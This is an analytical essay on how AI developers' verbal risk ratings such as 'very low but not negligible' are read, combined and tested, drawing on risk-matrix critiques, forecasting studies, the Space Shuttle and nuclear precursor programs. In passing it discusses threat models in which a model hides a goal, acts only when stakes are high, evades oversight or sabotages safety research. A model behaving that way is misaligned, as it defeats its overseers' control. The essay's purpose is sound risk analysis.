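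Readers disagree widely about "possible", the nearest plain word to "not negligible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses as its benchmark an older survey by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, which combined 20 studies of how people interpret such expressions. Some readers took "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so the average of 37% represents neither group well. Kent's rule of writing "possible" when no odds are available is therefore less neutral than he hoped. In Anthropic's phrase, "very low" should rule out the higher reading, which is one good reason to keep it with "not negligible".

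None of the experiments described above tested "very low but not negligible" itself. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing separate groups the full phrase, each half alone, and the two halves in reverse order, while varying the severity of the event. Participants should answer in the form "1 in ___" so they can express probabilities far below 1%. Anthropic could also try the phrase on regulators and journalists before publication, and print the range if their answers span several orders of magnitude.

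Comparisons such as "very low, but higher than for previous models", the rating for Claude Mythos Preview, raise a separate problem, because people may describe a large relative increase in a small risk as slight. In *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, Elsaesser and Henrion (2013) had 19 technical staff at the research organization MITRE choose phrases for 747 changes in probability. The choice depended mainly on the difference between the old and new probabilities, not their ratio. A rise of less than about 9 percentage points fell in the mildest class, "a little more likely", and so would a fivefold increase from 1% to 5%.

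If people used the same rule for very small probabilities, they would also call a hundredfold increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 "a little" higher. The experiment covered only 1% to 99%, and Elsaesser and Henrion warned that the pattern might change at the extremes. But a reader who did follow this rule would seriously underestimate a change that matters because of its ratio. A developer could avoid the problem by writing "about ten times higher than for previous models", even if it could not state the starting probability.

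### When a language model does the reading

Many people will ask an AI model to summarize long risk reports for them. The model then has to interpret the developer's words and choose its own. Two studies from 2026 tested parts of this process.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to rate 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their average numbers were close to the human ones. "Possible" again caused the most disagreement, with an average of 51% for the models. The models gave both positive and negative words somewhat higher numbers than people did. The excess was about 2 percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that difference was weak.

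In a second test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked the same model what number the phrase meant. The most consistent model, GPT-5.5, missed the original number by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Four of the weaker models did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. An error of 4.5 points is tolerable in a weather forecast, but it is far larger than the whole range of probabilities that "very low" might cover in a risk report. Because the models had to answer in whole numbers, the test could not show whether they distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. The fixed list of expressions in the first test did not include "low" or "negligible".

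A model's reading of a rating may also depend on what the model already treats as true. Petridis and colleagues summarize earlier work which found that language models interpreted an expression as a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they already treated as true, and that this bias was much larger than in people. Two models that assess the dangers of AI differently might therefore give different numbers for the same rating of the same company.

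*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models turn numbers into words. The models received sets of 100 numerical risk estimates for events such as floods and cancer, and gave one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the estimate was. The calibration score ran from 0 to 1 and mainly measured whether a model used stronger words for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and most of the others did much worse. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40, although several did better when the researchers measured uncertainty in another way. The models used phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the estimates were close together or widely spread.

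This weakness matters for ratings that give both a risk level and a degree of confidence, such as Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. A model's summary could easily keep "low" but convey the uncertainty less clearly. The evidence is indirect, because the models in the study turned numbers into words rather than summarizing a company's report. The lowest probability tested was 5%, and GPT-5.4's successors may handle such qualifications better or worse.

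Neither study tested the most likely error, in which a model replaces one phrase with a slightly different one. "Very low but not negligible" might become "very low", "minimal" or "small but real", each of which would give the user a different impression. A developer could check for this before publication by asking several widely used models to summarize its report. It could also compare versions with and without printed ranges, since a model may be more likely to copy "1 in 10,000" exactly than a verbal phrase.

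## Combining ratings across pathways, models and developers

Even a reader who knew exactly what Anthropic meant by every phrase in a risk report would have to combine the phrases to judge the total risk. The overall risk from a model depends on several pathways, and the risk to the public depends on many models from several developers. Combining probabilities takes addition and multiplication, which can't be done with words until someone assigns them numbers.

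Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that a scale from "very low" to "very high" is ordinal. It ranks its classes but gives no distances or ratios between them, so "low" could be twice as much as "very low" or a thousand times as much. A common workaround is to number the classes and multiply the probability number by the severity number.

Krisper lists several ways to assign numbers to five classes, and the choice can reverse a ranking. With the numbers 1 to 5, a risk of very low probability and very high severity scores 1 × 5 = 5, while one of low probability and medium severity scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the numbers double from class to class (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the same two risks score 16 and 8, so the first risk ranks higher. If the numbers start at 0, the first risk scores 0 however severe it is.

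Some of these schemes come close to real arithmetic. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability. Krisper objects to this too, but he describes the ranks as logarithmic. Adding ranks makes sense if they stand for numbers and each number is the same multiple of the one below. If each number is ten times the one below, ranks 2 and 3 stand for 100 and 1,000, and their sum, rank 5, stands for the product, 100,000.

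### Adding up pathways

If eight independent pathways each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.999^8, or about 99.2%, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.8%. Five developers in the same position have forty pathways between them, which raises the chance to about 3.9% if all forty are independent.

Suppose "very low" covers anything up to 1%, and five developers each have eight pathways to catastrophe, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per pathway. Each developer's total is then about 0.8%, so all five could honestly publish a rating of "very low" while the public faced a risk of about 1 in 25. If the chance per pathway were 1 in 100,000 instead, the total for all forty would be about 1 in 2,500, which is still very low on the same definition.

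Risks from successive models add up in the same way. A developer that releases four models a year for five years, each with a total risk of 1 in 1,000, runs a risk of about 2% over that period. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles with each new model, five models add up to 31 in 10,000, and the last contributes 16 of those, more than the other four combined. A long run of "very low" ratings for older models is then little reassurance. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would have to make faster progress on mitigations "if we are to keep risks low".

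Keeping a model private removes only part of its contribution to the total risk. Axios reported that Anthropic decided not to release its internal Model 2. This prevents harm from customers' use of the model, but several of the pathways, such as sabotage of safety research, involve Anthropic's own use of its models.

The pathways are probably not independent, because one hidden goal could lead a model into several of them and one gap in monitoring could conceal them all. If each of the eight pathways has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one occurring ranges from 0.1%, if they all occur together or not at all, to 0.8%, the sum of the individual chances, if no two can occur together.

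Dependence between pathways also affects how likely catastrophes are to occur together. In one example, there is a 1% chance that a model can evade its developer's oversight. If it can, each of the eight pathways has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and if it can't, there is no risk. Each pathway still has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.57%. But if one pathway did lead to a catastrophe, the chance for each of the other seven would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Risks could be linked in the same way across companies that train their models by similar methods.

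Expected harm is simpler to combine, because the expected harms from separate pathways can be summed even if the pathways are not independent. This requires that the harms themselves add up, which they don't when two catastrophes would kill the same people. In August, Anthropic defined risk as expected harm. Under that definition, dependence between pathways matters much less to the total.

Dividing a risk into parts can also make it look smaller. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting, in which the public gets a warning if any one severity class has a probability of at least 10%. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse does produce one.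 A developer could unintentionally get the same result by splitting one threat into many pathways and rating each separately.

To fix this, Taggart and Wilke make the severity classes overlap, so that the forecaster gives the chance of moderate weather or worse, then of severe weather or worse, and so on. An AI developer could similarly estimate the chance of at least a million deaths by any pathway before breaking it down.

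Readers who combine the words themselves may even move their estimate in the wrong direction. Mislavsky and Gaertig, in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants and found that people tend to average numerical forecasts but "count" verbal ones. When two advisers both called an event "likely", participants concluded it was "very likely". Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, reports that the effect also works downward, with two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moving people toward "quite unlikely".

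This can be reasonable when the advisers have separate evidence about the same event, but it is a mistake when the ratings are for separate pathways, because each additional pathway adds to the total risk. Participants in these studies heard several opinions about one event, so it is unclear whether people would treat a list of pathways the same way. If they did, a table of eight "very low" pathways would lead them to think the overall risk was lower than the risk from any one of them.

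### Multiplying along a chain

Anthropic's August formula multiplies probability, harm and the share of harm left unmitigated. The company rated severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and its mitigation "somewhat likely". The next table applies two official scales to "very unlikely". Neither scale has an entry for "somewhat likely", so the table assumes that 30% to 50% of the harm would get through.

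| Scale | "Very unlikely" | Assumed share unmitigated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 | 5–20% | 30–50% | 1.5–10% |
| IPCC guidance | 0–10% | 30–50% | 0–5% |

These figures illustrate how ambiguous the words are and are not Anthropic's estimate. They also leave out the unrated harm factor. If we measure harm as the chance that unmitigated misalignment of this kind ends in a catastrophe, that chance would have to be under 1 in 150 at the bottom of the American range, and under 1 in 1,000 at the top, to keep the whole product below 1 in 10,000. Both seem very optimistic for misalignment that is already severe, pervasive and out of control. Anthropic therefore probably meant something well below 5% by "very unlikely", or else its "very low" includes risks above 1 in 10,000.

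The ambiguity grows with each step in a chain. If a chain has three steps and the word used to rate each one covers a tenfold range, the product covers a thousandfold range.

A safety argument can be unlikely to hold as a whole even if each of its steps is likely. One of Anthropic's August arguments about mitigation has, roughly, four steps. A model causing harm would probably make several attempts, many of these would probably fall where the company was monitoring, the company would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the catastrophe. If each step is "likely" in the American sense of 55% to 80%, given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is between 9% and 41%. Under Directive 203, that is "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

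For the conclusion to reach 55%, the four steps would need an average probability of about 86%, which is "very likely" on the directive's scale. Anthropic may well have had such figures in mind. Harm could also fail to occur for reasons outside the chain, such as a mistake by the model. But a reader can't infer a "likely" conclusion from four "likely" steps without knowing how probable each step is.

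### Why more uncertainty can mean more risk

Anthropic raised its August rating to "low" but maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted by The Next Web. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating on mathematical grounds as well as out of caution, because it can raise a small risk even when the middle estimate does not change.

An analyst might think the probability of a catastrophe lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and spread her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale. The right figure would then be as likely, in her view, to fall between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so her median is 1 in 100,000. The mean of such a spread between a lower end *a* and an upper end *b* is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Her mean is therefore 0.000099 / 4.605, which is 0.00215%,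 or about 1 in 46,500.

Some incidents then make her less sure of her reasoning, and she widens the range by a factor of ten at each end, to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the mean rises about fivefold, to 0.0109%, or about 1 in 9,200. Adding smaller probabilities at the bottom can lower the mean only slightly, since they can't go below zero, while adding larger ones at the top raises it a great deal. About 90% of the new mean comes from the highest quarter of her distribution, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

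The mean is the right figure for expected harm. Someone who thinks an urn is equally likely to have 1 red ball in 10 or 1 in 1,000 should put the chance of drawing red at about 5%, the average of the two. If "very low" ended at 1 in 10,000, the analyst's risk would have moved from "very low" to "low" when she widened her range, even though her median had not changed. An organization in her position could say that its best guess was still "very low" but that the risk was now "low", if the guess was a median and the rating was a mean. Anthropic published no such distribution, so it is unclear whether it reasoned this way.

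Greater uncertainty does not always raise the mean. It lowers the mean if it extends only downward, and leaves it unchanged if it is symmetrical in percentage points. The mean also depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If the analyst widened her range again, to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100, her median would still be 1 in 100,000, but her mean would be 0.072%, about 34 times the original figure. Someone could raise almost any rating by claiming to be uncertain enough, so a developer that cites uncertainty should explain why it takes the highest probabilities in its range seriously. One good reason would be a substantial chance that its main argument is flawed.

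Wide uncertainty also makes it risky to add up best guesses. For eight pathways, each with the wider distribution, the medians add up to 1 in 12,500 but the means to about 1 in 1,150, almost eleven times as much. A verbal rating hides this difference because it does not specify whether it describes a median or a mean. Krisper makes a related complaint, that choosing a class replaces the assessor's own uncertainty with the width of the class.

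### Cox's case against risk matrices

Many organizations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with probability classes along one side, severity classes along the other, and a rating or color in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

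One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. A cell might cover probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 and harms between a million and a billion deaths. Expected deaths within this cell would range from 1 to 100,000, but every risk in it would get the same rating.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent", but an ounce is a "negligible" spill, so the first machine is rated "medium" and the second "high". Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

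Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when the more probable risks tend to be the less severe ones. Suppose a matrix scores severity from 0 to 100 and divides both severity and probability at the halfway point. A risk in the lower half of both is "low", and a risk in the upper half of only one is "medium". A 40% chance of a harm of 35 is then "low", with an expected harm of 14, while a 60% chance of a harm of 15 is "medium", with an expected harm of 9. In both cases, the percentage and the severity add up to 75. If that is true of every risk, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected harm than every "low" one, so anyone who uses the matrix to choose the larger of the two will always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

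According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), such negative correlations are quite common because many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones. AI probably fits this pattern, with many minor incidents and a small chance of catastrophe. Real correlations are seldom as neat as the one in the example, so a real matrix would usually do better than this one.

Cox also argued that, to avoid the worst errors, a matrix must at least ensure that every risk with the highest rating is greater than every risk with the lowest. He added that a small change in probability or severity should not move a risk straight from the lowest rating to the highest, and that risks with the same rating should be of roughly similar size. Krisper reports that only one arrangement of a three-by-three grid with evenly spaced classes and three ratings meets these conditions. That arrangement rates every risk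 in the lowest probability class "low", however severe it is. This suits catastrophes poorly, which is a good reason to use logarithmic classes for them.

In practice, designers often ignore these conditions. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a review examined 30 petroleum engineering papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice. JPT, a petroleum trade magazine, reported that most of the papers assigned colors inconsistently and that some "red" cells were less risky than some "yellow" ones.

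### What matrices and words are still good for

Because of these problems, Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, while Cox concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

Taggart and Wilke tried to repair the matrix instead. In their example, a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney defines "moderate or greater" as more than 100 millimeters in a day, with higher thresholds for "severe or greater" and "extreme". The probability classes also have exact limits, with "likely" meaning at least 40% but less than 70%. The forecaster chooses a probability class for each level of severity, and the service issues the highest warning that any of these choices calls for. As a result, the warning level never falls when the hazard becomes more likely or more severe. This answers the charge of incoherence, but only because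 every term is defined numerically, and very different probabilities can still fall in the same class.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) points out that most of the theoretical criticism concerns matrices with numerical axes, and that there has been little research on those that use words. Its two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in all, found that a matrix did not always convey risks better than a short text. People understood the matrix better when its labels reflected the real ratios between classes. In the National Risk Register, each class of probability is about five times the one before, so labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped more than labels of 1 to 5. A developer that wants to keep a verbal scale could print such multiples beside the words.

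Defenders of matrices and verbal ratings also reply that critics hold these tools to the wrong standard. The defenders use them to sort risks, start a discussion and direct attention to the worst problems, and leave calculation to other methods. This is a fair defense of some of what Anthropic does. A team deciding which of eight pathways to investigate first may need only a rough order, and estimating eight precise probabilities could waste effort on figures that nobody believes.

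The defense answers fewer of Cox's objections than it seems to, because some of them are about sorting. The fuel leak example involves a sorting error, as does rating a smaller risk "medium" and a larger one "low". Words that describe only probability can avoid this problem, but only if readers don't treat them as a ranking by expected harm. The defense also doesn't apply to an overall rating, because anyone who rates the total risk from several pathways has at least implicitly added them up. Anthropic's August formula makes the calculation explicit but uses words as its inputs.

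A developer could keep its verbal ratings and still control its total risk by setting a limit for each pathway, as aviation authorities did when they divided an allowed accident rate among possible failures. If a developer's total risk must stay below 1 in 10,000, each of eight pathways can have a limit of 1 in 80,000. If five developers share the same total, the limit for each pathway falls to 1 in 400,000. These limits work however the pathways depend on one another, because the total risk can't exceed the sum of the pathway risks. They do not cover a pathway that nobody has thought of, and they help only if someone can tell a risk of 1 in 80,000 from one of 1 in 8,000.

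## Testing ratings of rare events against outcomes

Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 80,000 from one of 1 in 8,000 by observing a few cases. Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts can learn from outcomes whether their probabilities are too high or too low, because they make hundreds of forecasts and many of the events happen. An AI developer publishes only a few ratings a year, and if a rating of "very low" is right, the event should almost never happen.

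### Scoring a set of forecasts

To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and compare that probability with how often the events occurred. Small groups give erratic frequencies, so *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* also pooled neighboring probabilities. Its lowest pool ran from 1% to 5%, which combines forecasts that differ by up to a factor of five.

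Scoring rules give each forecast a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 1.20 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Under both rules, lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

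The two rules treat small probabilities very differently:

| Stated probability | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

If the event doesn't happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 differ by only 0.0001. For comparison, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event happens, the two scores differ by 0.02. The Brier rule depends on differences in percentage points, so saying 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100 adds about the same penalty, on average, as saying 51% when it is 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first error adds about 180 times as much penalty as the second. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for catastrophes, but nearly all of its advantage comes from cases in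 which the event happens. Each time it doesn't, the two forecasts' logarithmic scores differ by only 0.01.

Neither rule can score a verbal rating. If a developer rated 200 different risks "very low" and two of the events happened, the frequency would be 1%. That would match the rating if "very low" meant 0.5% to 2%, but it would be far too high if "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000. If the developer chose the range afterwards, it could pick one that fits the result. Without a range, outsiders can check only whether the ratings are in the right order, for example whether events rated "low" happen more often than events rated "very low".

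### How many event-free trials a small probability needs

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* trials without an event. Drug manufacturers use this rule for side effects that no patient in a clinical trial has had. It takes about 300 event-free trials to rule out probabilities above 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to rule out those above 1 in 10,000.

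The formula is an approximation for large *n*. After two event-free trials, the exact bound is 78%. If five of Anthropic's ratings had each covered a separate period with the same risk, five periods without a catastrophe would rule out only risks above 45% per period.

Comparing two particular probabilities is just as slow. Each reporting period without the event is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as likely if the event's probability per period is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 100. It takes about 331 such periods, or 83 years at four reports a year, to favor the smaller probability by 20 to 1. Two such periods favor it by only about 1.02 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 50.5%. Separating 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 to the same standard would take over 800 years.

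A single catastrophe would favor a risk of 1 in 100 per period over 1 in 1,000 by 10 to 1, and it would take about 254 periods without a catastrophe to cancel that evidence.

Counting conversations instead of reporting periods would give a developer millions of trials, and this works for harms that arise independently in each conversation, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose. A hidden goal that the model would act on only when the stakes were high enough can't be tested this way, because every conversation involves the same model and most give it no reason to act. Reporting periods are not ideal trials either, because the models and safeguards change from one period to the next. Sabotage in one period might also cause a disaster years later, so the outcome of a period that seemed safe may not be known yet.

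Human extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecast. Anyone who checks old estimates of its probability will therefore find that it did not happen, whether the true probability was 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. A forecaster who always gave tiny probabilities would have a near-perfect record whenever anyone checked, even if the true risk had been high.

Researchers can test calibration by pooling forecasts of different events, without repeating any one event. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about one of a thousand events rated at 1 in 1,000 should happen. But no AI developer rates a thousand catastrophes, so most of the forecasts would have to be about other kinds of events.

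### Verbal forecasts of ordinary events

Verbal forecasts can be accurate when each term corresponds to a number. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The finished reports expressed probabilities only in words, but the internal versions also gave a number out of ten for most forecasts. One forecast was that two countries were "very unlikely [1/10]" to decide on an offensive war within six months. The scale had nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10.

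The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts. About 16% had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into one. Two experts from outside the unit then determined what had happened. They couldn't give a clear verdict on about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, usually because the forecast was too vague. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained, about two-thirds of the total.

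The analysts' results were very good. In 94% of cases, they were on the right side of 50%. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, whereas someone who had given every event the overall frequency would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes broke the score into parts. Separating events that happened from those that didn't lowered it by 0.182, and poor calibration raised it by 0.016. The second figure is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all the forecasts, so its square root, 12.7 percentage points, is a typical gap.

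Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, with analysts giving probabilities too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on difficult subjects and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes thought this might reflect a professional habit of caution. An AI developer that chooses the next rating up as a safety margin, as Anthropic may have done in August, would deliberately produce the same pattern.

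Mandel and Barnes also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards. They replaced each probability *f* with *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*), which moves it away from 50% when *a* is greater than 1. The best value of *a*, 2.2, cut the typical gap to 4.2 points and turned 10% into about 0.8%. Rounding the results to the nearest value on the analysts' own scale then turned that 0.8% into zero, but raised the typical gap only to 4.6 points. The rounding made little difference to the accuracy of these political forecasts, but it would have reduced a small risk of catastrophe to zero.

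If outsiders add numbers to verbal ratings later, the test may measure the outsiders' own forecasts instead of the ratings. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses research in which people read US intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. Those estimates were strongly correlated with the readers' own forecasts, so the research may have measured the readers' accuracy instead of the reports'. The Canadian results avoid this problem because the numbers came from inside the unit.

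A larger follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. The researchers could translate into numbers and score only 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts.

These studies provide almost no evidence about probabilities below 1%. In the 2014 study, the smallest probability above zero was 1 in 10, so an analyst who thought an event had a 1 in 1,000 chance had to write 0 or 1 out of 10. A finer scale would not have helped much, because even if all 1,514 forecasts had concerned events with a 1 in 1,000 chance, there would have been a 22% chance that none happened.

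### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers gave a very small probability of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight, and the shuttle later flew often enough to test it. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of this probability in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

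NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. This calculation treats the risk as constant, although NASA changed the design after Challenger, but no reasonable adjustment would make the managers' figure plausible.

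Before Challenger was lost on the program's 25th mission, all 24 earlier missions had returned safely. Those successes excluded only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight. They slightly favored the managers' lower estimate, by about 1.27 to 1, because a safe flight is more likely if the risk is smaller. Until the accident, anyone who judged the two estimates by outcomes alone would have leaned toward the less accurate one.

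Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

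AI developers have no record of 2,900 similar systems. The shuttle's engineers also disagreed when they had less data. For the main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, engineers at a NASA center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Neither shuttle loss came from the main engines, so even 135 flights did not show whether 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 300 was closer.

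### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core will suffer serious damage by combining the failure rates of individual parts. *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2013) compares such estimates with the observed rate of core melts. Vendors and operators had calculated about one core melt per 50,000 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). The observed rate was one per 1,450, about 34 times as high. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that this method greatly underestimates the risk of accidents.

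The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on how accidents are counted. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event, and five if they count as three. A conservative engineering estimate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would have predicted about one event.

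If the expected number was one, there was about an 8% chance of three or more independent events and about a 0.4% chance of five or more. Bad luck is therefore a plausible explanation if Fukushima counts as one event, but hard to believe if it counts as three. The events at the three reactors were not independent, because one tsunami hit them all. But an estimate made separately for each reactor could easily miss this kind of shared cause.

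Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's rate would give seven to ten accidents over the same number of reactor-years, so they must have defined a core melt more broadly or counted reactors that the other study left out. People could have a similar dispute over ratings of AI risk if they had never agreed on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

The historical record also combines very different reactors, and an operator could argue that an accident in an old Soviet design is a poor guide to the risk at a modern plant elsewhere. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting examine whether operators learn from experience. If they do, the historical rate overstates today's risk. After an accident, AI developers could similarly argue that the model involved was an old one.

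Neither comparison gives a factor for correcting Anthropic's ratings. Shuttle managers were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, while some nuclear estimates may have been wrong by a factor of three or less. Both cases became well known partly because accidents happened, and estimates that turn out to be about right attract less attention. But the cases show that organizations with experienced engineers and detailed technical models can state a tiny probability that is far too low.

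### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to the harm in question but did not. Feynman argued that unless the risk of losing a shuttle was extremely small, there would be problems and near failures on flights before an accident. Such problems had occurred on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets, the part that later failed on Challenger.

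NASA had treated this erosion as reassuring. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion on one earlier flight, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood the cause well enough to predict how deep the next erosion would be. A near miss is evidence both that something went wrong and that the remaining protection held, and an organization that wants to keep flying has a reason to emphasize the second.

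*Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes a more systematic method used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Staff screen the reports that plants must file about operating problems. For a problem such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, given which equipment had failed and which still worked. For equipment that was broken but not needed, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was out of order. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

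Analysts can estimate the accident rate without waiting for an accident by adding up the chances that each near miss would have led to one. If a group of reactors had 100 near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents would be 0.1, a rate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years.

For the program's first report, which covered 1969 to 1979, analysts examined about 19,400 plant reports and found 169 precursors, from which they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The NRC gave a range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000, which included the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000, about a fourteenth as high. Sattison reports that analysts credited more reliable systems and added protection, but he warns against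 reading overall trends from later reports, because the selection criteria, methods and models kept changing. Anthropic also changed its methods between February and August, which makes its ratings hard to compare.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) lists the significant precursors that this method has identified. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant opened nine times and then stuck open. Analysts later put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. About eighteen months after the event, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the reactor's core suffered severe damage. The precursor program did not exist in 1977 and so gave no warning, but the case supports analyzing near misses promptly. The most recent event on the list, which runs to February 2020, was also at Davis-Besse, where inspectors in 2002 found serious damage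 to the head of the reactor vessel along with other problems. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

Counting near misses without weighting them by risk can mislead. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, less than 3% of the count, accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk.

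The NRC also assigns a probability to the words "very low". Its inspectors rate a problem as having "very low safety significance" when it implies a core-damage probability of less than 1 in a million. "Low to moderate" covers 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and "high" covers 1 in 10,000 and above. These ratings apply to one problem at one reactor, not to a plant's total risk, so an AI developer could not simply copy the scale. But the scale shows that a safety regulator can attach ordinary risk words to very small probabilities and use them in routine work.

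Sattison describes the conditions this system depends on. The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC has inspectors permanently on site, so it can readily tell when a plant fails to report one. Analysts also have to be able to trust the risk models to include the important ways an accident could develop. If an event does not fit any of the modeled paths, the models may be inadequate. Near misses are therefore not a fully independent check on an engineering estimate, because analysts use much the same kind of model to judge how close each event came to an accident.

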